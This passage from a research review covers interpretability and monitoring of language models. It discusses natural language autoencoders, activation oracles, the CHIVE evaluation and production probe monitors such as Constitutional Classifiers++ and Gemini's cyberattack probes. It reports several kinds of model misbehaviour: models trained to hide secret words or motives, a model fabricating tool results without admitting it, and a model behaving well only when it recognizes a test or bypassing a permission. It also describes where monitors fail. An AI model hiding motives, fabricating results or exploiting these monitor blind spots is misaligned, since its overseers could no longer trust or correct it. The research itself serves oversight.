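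Scoring the candidates also produced better answers. The researchers took the probability the oracle gave each of the 20 words as its answer and divided it by the total for all 20. Suppose the oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.60, "moon" 0.02 and the other 19 candidates 0.01 in total. In free text it will probably write "secret", but "moon" scores highest among the candidates, with 67 percent. Almost all wrong answers in free text named none of the candidates, and scoring the candidates found the secret word in a third to a half of those cases. Accuracy rose from between 22 and 43 percent to between 53 and 65 percent, so the oracles' output probabilities often identified the secret word when their free-text answers did not.

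The method needs a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown motive doesn't have, and it always picks one, even if the target model has no secret. For free text, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers. Confidence measured this way differed from actual accuracy by 6 to 18 percentage points on average, compared with 56 to 78 points for the confidence the oracle wrote as a number. Five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the sampling. But agreement doesn't show where an answer came from. On questions like those in PersonaQA, an oracle could repeat the same stereotype twenty times.

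### Identifying an activation and describing it

Natural language autoencoders have a built-in score, which measures how well the activation can be reconstructed from its description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a good score shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation.

The paper gives a hypothetical description that makes two claims, that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. Replacing the second with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

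In experiments where editing a description changed what the model did, the evidence for the description came from the model's behavior, not from the reconstruction score. For example, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" changed the end of a rhyme. According to the paper, confirming a description by another method works best for ordinary behavior, and there may be no independent check for hidden motives in a deployed model.

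A small example shows how a false text can pick out the right vector. Let h = (0.8, 0.6) be the activation from a conversation about trademark law, and g = (−0.6, 0.8) one from a conversation about cooking. From an accurate description of the first conversation, the reconstructor produces (0.96, 0.28). Changing "trademark" to "copyright" makes the description false and moves the reconstruction slightly, to (0.936, 0.352). All these vectors have length 1, so their dot products are cosines:

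| Description | Cosine with h (trademark law) | Cosine with g (cooking) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate ("trademark") | 0.94 | −0.35 |
| False ("copyright") | 0.96 | −0.28 |

Both descriptions clearly identify h. The false one even scores higher, because the small shift happened to go in the right direction.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B, including the same change from "trademark" to "copyright". The test compared two descriptions at a time by checking which one the reconstructor turned into a vector closer to the activation. The original description was closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but closer than versions with one altered claim only 60.2 percent of the time (95 percent interval, 47 to 73 percent). The altered descriptions also retrieved the right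 activation from among 40 candidates 94.9 percent of the time, compared with 95.0 percent for the originals.

This happened because the reconstruction already missed the true activation by about 22 degrees, and changing one word moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error. A false claim therefore increased the error by only 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the score penalized new wording far more than a false claim.

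The 60.2 percent is less certain than it looks, because Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check descriptions from the released Qwen2.5 7B autoencoder against the source text, and it classified 93 percent of the claims as unsupported or contradicted. If many of Denamganaï's claims were false before they were altered, the judge was often choosing between two false claims, and no judge could do much better than chance at that. The measured angles are better evidence because they don't depend on this assumption.

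Chalnev's autoencoder gave the earliest sign of the problem. According to Denamganaï, its descriptions could be used to pick the right activation from among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, yet linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. Chalnev took the retrieval result mostly as confirmation that activations could be converted to text and back, not as evidence that the descriptions were good. In a later experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï also summarizes, reconstruction did little to favor more plausible descriptions. An autoencoder whose warm start taught it to make implausible claims reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, although a language model judged only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent of the normal one's.

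Training a description to support reconstruction may favor confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed steady during training, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose as reconstruction improved. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description contained "Kristopher Ellis" and "Scott Gellell". An invented name that resembles the real one can still help the reconstructor. However, this measure would also count a correct statement about the model's plans as unsupported, because the source text doesn't state them.

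Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how many specific claims the reconstruction depends on. Flipping 1,517 claims one at a time noticeably changed the reconstruction for only about 2 percent of them. The true share is probably higher, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. But probes also recovered specific facts from these activations only about a third as well as they recovered the general subject. Many invented details therefore seem to fill gaps where the activation holds little information, which is a different problem from a verbalizer overlooking information that is there.

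### Three proposed repairs

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, try to reduce confabulation by splitting the decoder's work between two models. The first reconstructs the source text from a single activation, without access to any question. The second answers questions from this reconstruction alone, so a researcher can check whether an answer has any basis in it.

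The researchers improved the first model with preference optimization. It wrote eight reconstructions of each text, and a scoring procedure rated each one on whether it supported correct answers about the text's gist and details, and on how well its names and numbers matched the source. Training then made the better reconstructions more likely relative to the worse ones. For Llama 3.1 8B activations, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 0.389 to 0.624 on a combined score for gist and detail, compared with 0.492 for the best earlier decoder. The same language model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain may reflect that model's scoring biases.

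In a test on one-sentence patient summaries, with a different judge, the new method made up a patient's name in 10 percent of cases, compared with 87 to 99 percent for three earlier decoders. It gave the correct name in only 3 percent. The rate of made-up names was already 6 percent before preference optimization, so the improvement came from the two-stage design. Optimization reduced the share of patients whose age was right to within two years from 49 to 27 percent, and in the main test it made over a third of the 4-billion-parameter model's outputs highly repetitive. The method does not address text inversion, because it trains the first model to recover the input.

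Lek and colleagues also target confabulation, but by changing the autoencoder's reward. Standard training scores the reconstructor on a single best guess, so a description can be informative without earning a higher reward. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out the last two, but the first two average to zero, so the best guess has the same expected squared error with or without the description.

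Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies midway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the description "horizontal" identifies (1, 0) as the original. The reward therefore depends on the whole distribution of activations that fit a description, not only on their average.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard reward (%) | Same, Flow-NLA (%) |
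|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3 | 72.8 |

The descriptions remained about as useful for classifying the source text, but most claims still lacked support. Neither the old reward nor the new one measures whether claims are true. A separate approach is to reward claims that a checker can verify.

Dingeto's proposal, called RECAP, addresses information that decoders fail to put into words, by making it easier to read in the first place. It trains the target model itself, adding a second term to the usual loss:

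L = L(next token) + w · L(linear heads)

The linear heads are small classifiers that predict chosen content from the activation, and w sets how much weight they get in training. The gradient also reaches the target model, so the model learns to keep that content linearly readable. Dingeto then tests the result with newly trained probes, in case the heads and the model have only adapted to each other.

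On Pythia-160M, a small open model, the chosen content was whether each of 64 words had appeared in the recent text. New probes detected these words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. Next-token loss rose by 0.010 nats, equivalent to about 1 percent less probability on the correct token, and this rise was indistinguishable from zero. When a new verbalizer named words from the text, 44 percent were correct, compared with 6 percent without RECAP. A probe was still more accurate than the verbalizer. It ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP, so it could also help catch confabulations about the chosen words.

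RECAP covers only content that developers choose in advance, and its effect fades within a few hundred steps of further training without the heads. The words in this test also came from the input, so the result provides no evidence about privileged information. Swapping the activations that held those words barely changed the model's behavior, so a description of such an activation could be true and still not explain anything the model does.

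## Whether the written descriptions help to explain behavior

An accurate description of an activation may not help explain why the model acted as it did. In the audit described earlier, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) helped an agent find a model's hidden motive. This was encouraging, but researchers had trained that motive into the model. In later studies of models' ordinary mistakes and oddities, the descriptions added little to what a careful reader could learn from the text.

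### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model would do with a different prompt. They built a system called CHIVE, which finds unexpected behavior in ordinary use and traces its causes by experiment. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing this function:

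randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and floor rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were named a and b instead of max and min, it misstated the range in 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" still produced the error 57 percent of the time. With a comment explaining what the parameters really do, the error rate was still 73 percent. The names seem to have influenced Gemma's answers more than the arithmetic did.

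CHIVE first has the target model answer each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags odd behavior and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it. An agent then tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behavior occurs after each one. Each selected experiment becomes a claim that the edit changes the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The researchers discard claims where the change fell in between.

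Renaming the parameters cut the error rate from 87 to 3 percent, so the claim about that edit is true. Removing the rest of the script raised it from 87 to 93 percent, so a claim about that edit would be false. False claims are plausible by design because they describe edits the agent thought worth testing. The true and false labels don't depend on whether the agent's explanation was right.

Claude Opus 4.8 then read a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. It could not edit the prompt or steer the model, since that would amount to running the experiment. The table gives AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma, including results from repeating the test with two other predictors.

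| Evidence available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The researchers allowed more queries, supplied more token positions and had Claude Fable 5 tune the prompts overnight, but none of these changes helped. The result was the same when the target model was Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning.

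### Why the descriptions did not help

The tools influenced Opus's answers. With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones, because the descriptions mostly led it to conclude that an edit would have no effect.

This conclusion was sometimes right. For example, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. Opus correctly predicted that Gemma would still recommend it if the user specified that the chatbot must reply in natural language, because the NLA's descriptions did not reflect the distinction between models that generate text and models that only encode it.

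In another case, Gemma called a tool for the Twitch channel "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default value of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behavior. Without the descriptions, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

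The descriptions almost never said explicitly that the edited feature caused the behavior. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the NLA's output for such statements, and it found them for only three of 479 true claims, or 0.6 percent. Vaguer supporting hints appeared for 47 percent of true claims, but also for 30 percent of false ones. Adding these hints to the prediction from the transcript raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

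One defense of NLAs is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. The researchers therefore revisited four case studies from the original NLA paper, including the unexpected Russian replies and the rigged calculator. They described only the behavior to two Claude models whose training data predated the paper, and asked for five possible causes. The published cause was among the first three guesses in 60 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the case and the model. People who already knew the answers wrote the descriptions of the behavior, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the result weakens the impression that those causes would have been hard to think of without an NLA.

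The second half of the study suggests that it is possible to predict the claims better than a careful reading of the transcript does. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no to tens of thousands of claims about their own behavior. On new claims, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8. On a larger set that included claims with vaguer causes, they beat it by 0.015 and 0.033.

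The training also carried over to a different task. Qwen3-8B judged moral disputes after the user had stated an opinion, and was then asked whether it would have answered differently without that opinion. Before training, it always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed its judgment and 9 percent of those where it had not, compared with 67 and 12 percent for Opus.

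This success apparently didn't come from introspection, because Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same claims about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did. Likewise, Qwen predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama did when trained on claims about Llama. Thousands of measured examples taught both models what tends to sway Qwen, which Opus had not learned by reading Qwen's activations.

### Reasoning within a single pass

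CHIVE's claims are about causes in the prompt. Descriptions might be more useful for explaining reasoning that a model does without writing it down. In June 2026, two researchers tested this on about 900 competition problems for school students. They made Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B answer immediately, and used a released NLA to describe the last activation before each answer.

In the best cases, the method worked as hoped. Gemma answered 2 when asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), and the description mentioned the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer.

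Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. Of the descriptions produced before Gemma's correct answers, 84 percent included the answer, but only 42 percent singled it out from other candidates, and just 16 percent contained anything resembling a coherent line of reasoning. Only one of the 78 descriptions produced before its wrong answers contained such reasoning. Llama's results were similar, and the NLA for Qwen did much worse.

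The reasoning in a description might also come from the verbalizer rather than the activation. A verbalizer that can recover the problem from the activation and guess the answer can write a plausible solution itself. This would explain why coherent reasoning appeared mostly before correct answers, which are easier to justify. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write fake descriptions from the problem statements alone. The best of ten fakes led to reconstructions as accurate as those from the real description, although a single fake usually did not.

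Another test varied only the price of a can of soup in one problem. All three NLAs reconstructed the resulting activations less accurately than if they had output the average of those activations every time, so readers can't rely on the descriptions to track a change in a number.

Even one striking success is ambiguous evidence that the descriptions explain behavior. One problem asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, which gives 65 and 63, but Gemma wrote 561. The description referred to Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, and 561 is the smallest of these. Editing this confusion out of the description and steering Gemma with the difference produced the correct answer. But across 65 promising problems, such edits corrected 11 answers, while vectors taken from other problems corrected 10, so disturbing the activation was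 apparently often enough to correct an answer.

The negative results don't prove that the NLAs missed any reasoning. The NLAs read a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, where Gemma may not yet have computed its answer. In a rough check, a probe predicted the first token of the answer about 80 percent of the time at the last layer, but at the layer the NLA reads, it did no better than always guessing "1". These models may also do little reasoning of this kind on problems they mostly get wrong.

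### Activation oracles on safety tasks

A separate trial in early 2026 tested the released activation oracle for Qwen3 32B on several safety-related questions. About half of its answers were too vague to be useful. When the target model was about to answer an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept predicting "10" or "12", even for a problem whose answer was −8,369.

The most informative test used short passages, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred both when the model had all the information it needed and when some was missing. Because the words were identical, only the model's state could differ. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases.

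In the trial, the oracle also had to explain why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10 percent of its answers were correct and specific, but a language model could give some of these from the preceding text, and excluding them left about 5 percent. The oracle did better at detecting a weak steering vector for pirate talk, and did so before the output had visibly changed.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues replied in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that some of these failures came from how the oracle was used. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. When asked whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, but comparing its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. This bias can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC in the earlier trial, on its own version of the task, was only 0.60,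 though from just 20 prompts.

The oracle also gave better explanations when it received more activations. Its explanations of why the model was about to change course scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. A language model reading the full text scored lower than 2.10.

Bauer and colleagues also changed the training questions. The older ones were about the contents of a prompt, which rewards text inversion and encourages guessing when the activations don't contain the answer. For the new questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part, while the oracle received activations only from the first. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the first part's text. This change raised the score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, on a scale where guessing scores 0. Supplying five neighboring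 layers, using more of the model's own writing and inserting the activations more strongly raised it to 0.435.

The new oracles were less vague and invented fewer details, but both problems were still common, and in many settings the model's written reasoning gave the same insight. Karvonen and colleagues also used the CHIVE test on oracles trained on similar data, and these did no better than the original oracle.

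### Tests modeled on audits

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing asked whether NLAs for Qwen3-8B could reveal things the model doesn't report itself. The model read blog posts, old books and English essays, and had to identify the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of a few activations than when it read the text.

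This is better evidence than most earlier tests provide, because an ordinary copy of the model could not do as well by reconstructing the text and answering from it. It doesn't rule out text inversion entirely, since the verbalizer may have become better at inferring such answers from text than the chat model it came from. Claude Opus 4.8 was also much more accurate than either method when it read the text, so an auditor with access to a stronger model would gain little here.

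A second test is closer to CHIVE. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen chose the marked wrong option, removing the mark showed whether it would have made the same mistake anyway. A judge then tried to infer from the NLA's description whether the mark had misled Qwen. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the NLA raised it much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would otherwise have done.

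Evidence from Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* complicates this explanation. Sood asked two models survey questions with and without pressure towards one option, such as a stated opinion or a claim that most people had chosen it. A simple classifier given the NLA's descriptions could identify the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. It was much worse at identifying whether the pressure had *changed* the answer, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.60.

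Linear probes on the same activations did better by 0.06 to 0.28, so the activations held relevant information that the descriptions left out. The probes may only have detected that a model was undecided and therefore easy to sway. Sood also added a sentence to each description stating whether the pressure had worked. Reconstructions were no more accurate when the sentence was true than when it was false, so training would not have rewarded the verbalizer for reporting the outcome correctly.

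In another test, on fabrication, researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible and kept the transcripts in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of these transcripts referred to "mock license records" or fake audit results, while descriptions from honest transcripts suggested fabrication only about 1 percent of the time. The results varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs, but they did show that long transcripts can be covered with fewer descriptions by averaging the activations over a window of tokens. Averaging over 64 positions shrinks a signal present at only one of them to a 64th of its strength but preserves a signal present at all of them. It therefore helped to detect fabrication, which spans a whole passage, but made it harder to find the secret word in Taboo, whose signal appears mainly where the assistant's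 turn begins.

### Better inputs, true claims and longer training

Bazzani and Mossing also modified the NLA, which normally reads one layer at one position, to read 28 layers and a weighted average of the activations at earlier positions. It still had to reconstruct only the one layer. The extra layers helped where the relevant information sits early in the network, as with some of the Taboo words, and the earlier positions helped identify a book's period.

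To reduce confabulation, they added a reward for true claims. A judge compared each description with the preceding text and with several continuations written by the model, and gave it a score s from 1 to 9. The added reward was

β (s − 5) / 4

so a perfect score added β and the lowest subtracted it. The constant β was small enough that reconstruction still counted for about half of the variation in reward. Fifty steps of this at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, with little loss elsewhere except in detecting injected concepts. Applying the reward throughout training reduced false claims mainly by making the descriptions vague. The judge also ignored claims that it could not check, including claims about the model's inner state, which are often the ones an auditor cares about most.

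Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at finding secret words and injected concepts, but got worse at identifying a book's period and at naming a plausible method behind an immediate answer to a mathematics problem. Reconstruction improved throughout. This is probably because descriptions have limited space, and details that help the reconstructor displace those that help an auditor. If so, developers can't rely on the reconstruction score to decide when to stop training.

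### Implanted traits and natural causes

Karvonen and colleagues point to the way researchers implant traits as the reason these tools found hidden motives in model organisms but failed to explain a coding mistake. When a model trained to keep the word "moon" secret has "moon" in its activations, the word stands out because it appears nowhere in the conversation. The parameter names that misled Gemma were already in the prompt and the wrong range was in the answer, so a description that mentions both without saying how they are related adds nothing.

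Other work supports the idea that implanted traits are unusually visible. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. They ran both versions on unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about cakes made it write about baking in reply to unrelated prompts. An agent given readings of these differences identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. NLAs can also detect these traces. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, the most informative positions come before the user's prompt.

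A trait may be harder to find when a model acquires it in a less artificial way. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time on average. The rate was 16.3 percent when a different model learned the quirk from the ordinary answers of one of these models, and 10.8 percent when the researchers built the quirk into the model's normal post-training.

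Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated training data removes most of the traces. Szablewski and colleagues could not confirm this as a general rule. In their eight comparisons, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as easy in four. Their models have only about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger ones, but given these results, it is risky to judge a tool by one model organism.

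Artificial training probably accounts for only part of the disagreement, because the tests also involve different questions. The goal of an audit is to find what is unusual about a model, and a single telling word can be enough. In CHIVE, the task is to identify which feature of a prompt caused a particular response, and a strong reader is given the same prompt for comparison. Denamganaï argues formally that secrets learned in fine-tuning are the only case where a reader of activations can outperform a reader of the transcript. This holds for an ideal reader, but real readers miss things, so activations could also help when the evidence is in the text but hard to recognize. Using CHIVE's questions with model organisms would help separate the effect of the training from the effect of the question.

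Samuel Marks, who supervised the CHIVE study, considers it a fair test that lowered his confidence in the tools, but he thinks it didn't cover their most promising use. In a comment on the accompanying post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, he gives the example of a model that refrains from serious harm only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers can't easily build a realistic scenario in which a model could kill someone, so they can't determine whether this is why the model refrains by editing the prompt.

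The same post discusses how Anthropic uses such readings in its system cards, usually to support claims about what a model believed, such as that it regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate. That belief is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission without it, which is the kind of causal claim that the tools failed to support. Most of these case studies also lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so it is unclear how much the tools contributed.

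## Monitors that score every token

Text decoders are still mainly tools for investigators, but Google and Anthropic already run probes on their users' conversations. Probes use little enough compute to run on every conversation, but this raises two problems that matter much less in a test on a few thousand labeled texts. First, a 500-token answer yields 500 scores, which the monitor has to turn into one decision. Second, almost all conversations are harmless, so even a monitor that rarely flags a harmless one can raise more false alarms than true ones.

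### From many scores to one decision

Suppose a monitor flags an answer if its overall score exceeds 0.5. One short answer has token scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and another has 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. Common ways of combining the scores give these results:

| Rule | Answer with one spike | Steadily high answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 0.85 | 0.67 |
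| Highest exponential moving average | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Highest three-token average | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Mean | 0.26 | 0.66 |

The maximum flags both answers, while the three-token average flags only the steadily high one. The exponential moving average updates a running score m with each new token score s:

m(t) = α s(t) + (1 − α) m(t−1)

The table uses α = 0.5 and starts from m = 0. This rule is convenient during generation because the software has to store only one number. A smaller α smooths more but reacts later. The running score for the steadily high answer passes 0.5 at the third token with α = 0.5 and at the fifth with α = 0.3.

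A softmax-weighted mean gives each token a weight proportional to e^(ks). The table uses k = 5, which puts the result close to the maximum. With k = 1, the answer with the spike would score 0.39, and k = 0 gives the plain mean. Attention pooling learns the weights from data instead:

score = Σₜ e^(q·hₜ) (v·hₜ) / Σₜ e^(q·hₜ)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t. The learned vector v determines each token's score, and q determines how much that score counts.

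The best rule for combining token scores depends on the property being monitored. If only the last digits of a date are invented, averaging the scores can hide the error. Taking the maximum avoids this, but it becomes less reliable as texts get longer. If each token had an independent 0.01 percent chance of a stray high score, a 500-token answer would have about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

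### High-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares six such rules on conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers trained them on examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other collections, mostly of human-written text.

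Attention pooling, softmax weighting and the mean did best, with small differences between them. Reading only the last token consistently did poorly, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation. In one prompt, the word "jammer" had a high score, but the attention probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes.

The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters fine-tuned for the task. Prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation, assuming the target model is running anyway. However, a deployed monitor needs a strict threshold, where a probe with an AUROC above 0.9 can still perform poorly. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43 percent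 of high-stakes ones, compared with 55 percent for the best language model.

Real traffic would probably be harder still, because GPT-4o labeled both the training and the test data, and the researchers discarded cases it found ambiguous. The probe could also react to single words. It flagged a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, but not the same question without "emergency". Adding 32 labeled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved the probe significantly, and with more examples it beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

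McKenzie and colleagues also combined the two kinds of monitor. They sent a language model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged its scores with the probe's. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model checking only 40 percent of conversations, the combination performed as well as that model did when it checked all of them. This rule suits a test in which half the cases are high-stakes. In a service where harm is rare, a conversation with a median score is almost certainly harmless, so the language model should check the conversations with the highest scores instead.

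### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 percent of them while flagging 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It raises 90 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only 8 percent of its flags are correct. A monitor with the high-stakes probe's rates, which catches 43 percent of harmful conversations and flags 1 percent of harmless ones, would raise 43 true flags and about 10,000 false ones.

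A second, more accurate classifier can check the flagged conversations. It might, for example, confirm 90 percent of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly confirm 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| System | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 1,000 | 8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 81 | 10 | 89 |
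| More sensitive probe, then classifier | 89 | 500 | 15 |

In the second row, the classifier reads only about 1,090 conversations, but it wrongly clears nine harmful ones that the probe had caught. To catch more, the developer can lower the probe's threshold, since a flag from the probe no longer blocks anyone by itself. If the probe now catches 99 harmful conversations and also sends on 5 percent of the harmless ones, as in the third row, the system catches almost as many harmful conversations as the original probe with half the false alarms. However, the classifier then has to read about 50,000 conversations.

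These figures depend on the two stages making different mistakes. The harmless conversations that reach the classifier are those the probe wrongly flagged. If the classifier tends to make the same mistakes, it will clear fewer of these conversations than its usual error rate suggests.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic built a two-stage system to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first stage, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), is a linear probe that reads the activations of all layers, joined into one long vector. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. For a model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

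The training labels say only whether a whole exchange is harmful, but the probe has to judge each token as it appears. Suppose a harmful and a harmless answer begin with the same introduction. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that introduction, even though nothing in it is harmful. The researchers avoided this with two changes. First, they averaged the raw scores over the last 16 tokens, which gives z̄(t), so that one stray score counts for little. Then they weighted the usual penalty towards the positions with the highest scores:

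L = Σₜ ω(t) · penalty(y, sigmoid(z̄(t))), where ω(t) = e^(z̄(t)) / Σₜ′ e^(z̄(t′))

Here y is the label of the whole exchange. For three positions with averaged scores of −3, −3 and 2, the weights are about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. Compared with counting all positions equally, this weighting lowers the penalty from 2.07 to 0.17 if the exchange is harmful, so training barely penalizes the probe for treating the introduction as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the penalty rises from 0.74 to 2.10, because a single confident false alarm is enough to block an answer. Each change reduced the number of harmful answers the probe missed, and the two together worked best. Once deployed, the probe uses an exponential moving average instead of the 16-token average.

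On about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to test the safeguards, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Its errors also overlapped less with that classifier's than the errors of two separate classifiers did with each other, which makes it a good partner for one. In the final system, the probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score passes a threshold, the Haiku-based classifier reads the exchange too, and the decision depends on both:

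z(final) = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −4, the result is −0.7, so the classifier can overrule a moderately confident probe.

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent. For every million exchanges, that means 55,000 checks and 500 refusals. The researchers compared it with three earlier designs:

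| System | Computation (oldest system = 100) | Refusals on real traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The probe's main benefit was less computation, since in the paper's measurements the version with the probe refused slightly more than the two-classifier version before it. The drop in refusals that the paper emphasizes is from the 0.38 percent that Anthropic reported for its first such system. The computation figures are relative to the oldest safeguards, not to the computation needed to run Claude. Anthropic's first system added about 23 percent to the latter. If the oldest system in the table added about the same, the new one adds less than 1 percent. Some of the refused exchanges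 may have been harmful, so the refusal rate isn't a false alarm rate.

### Gemini and very long prompts

Google DeepMind's probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google drew on their findings for the probes it now uses in Gemini products. The probes in the study read the user's input, not the model's output, so they can stop an answer before it starts but can't detect an answer that turns harmful after an innocent-looking prompt.

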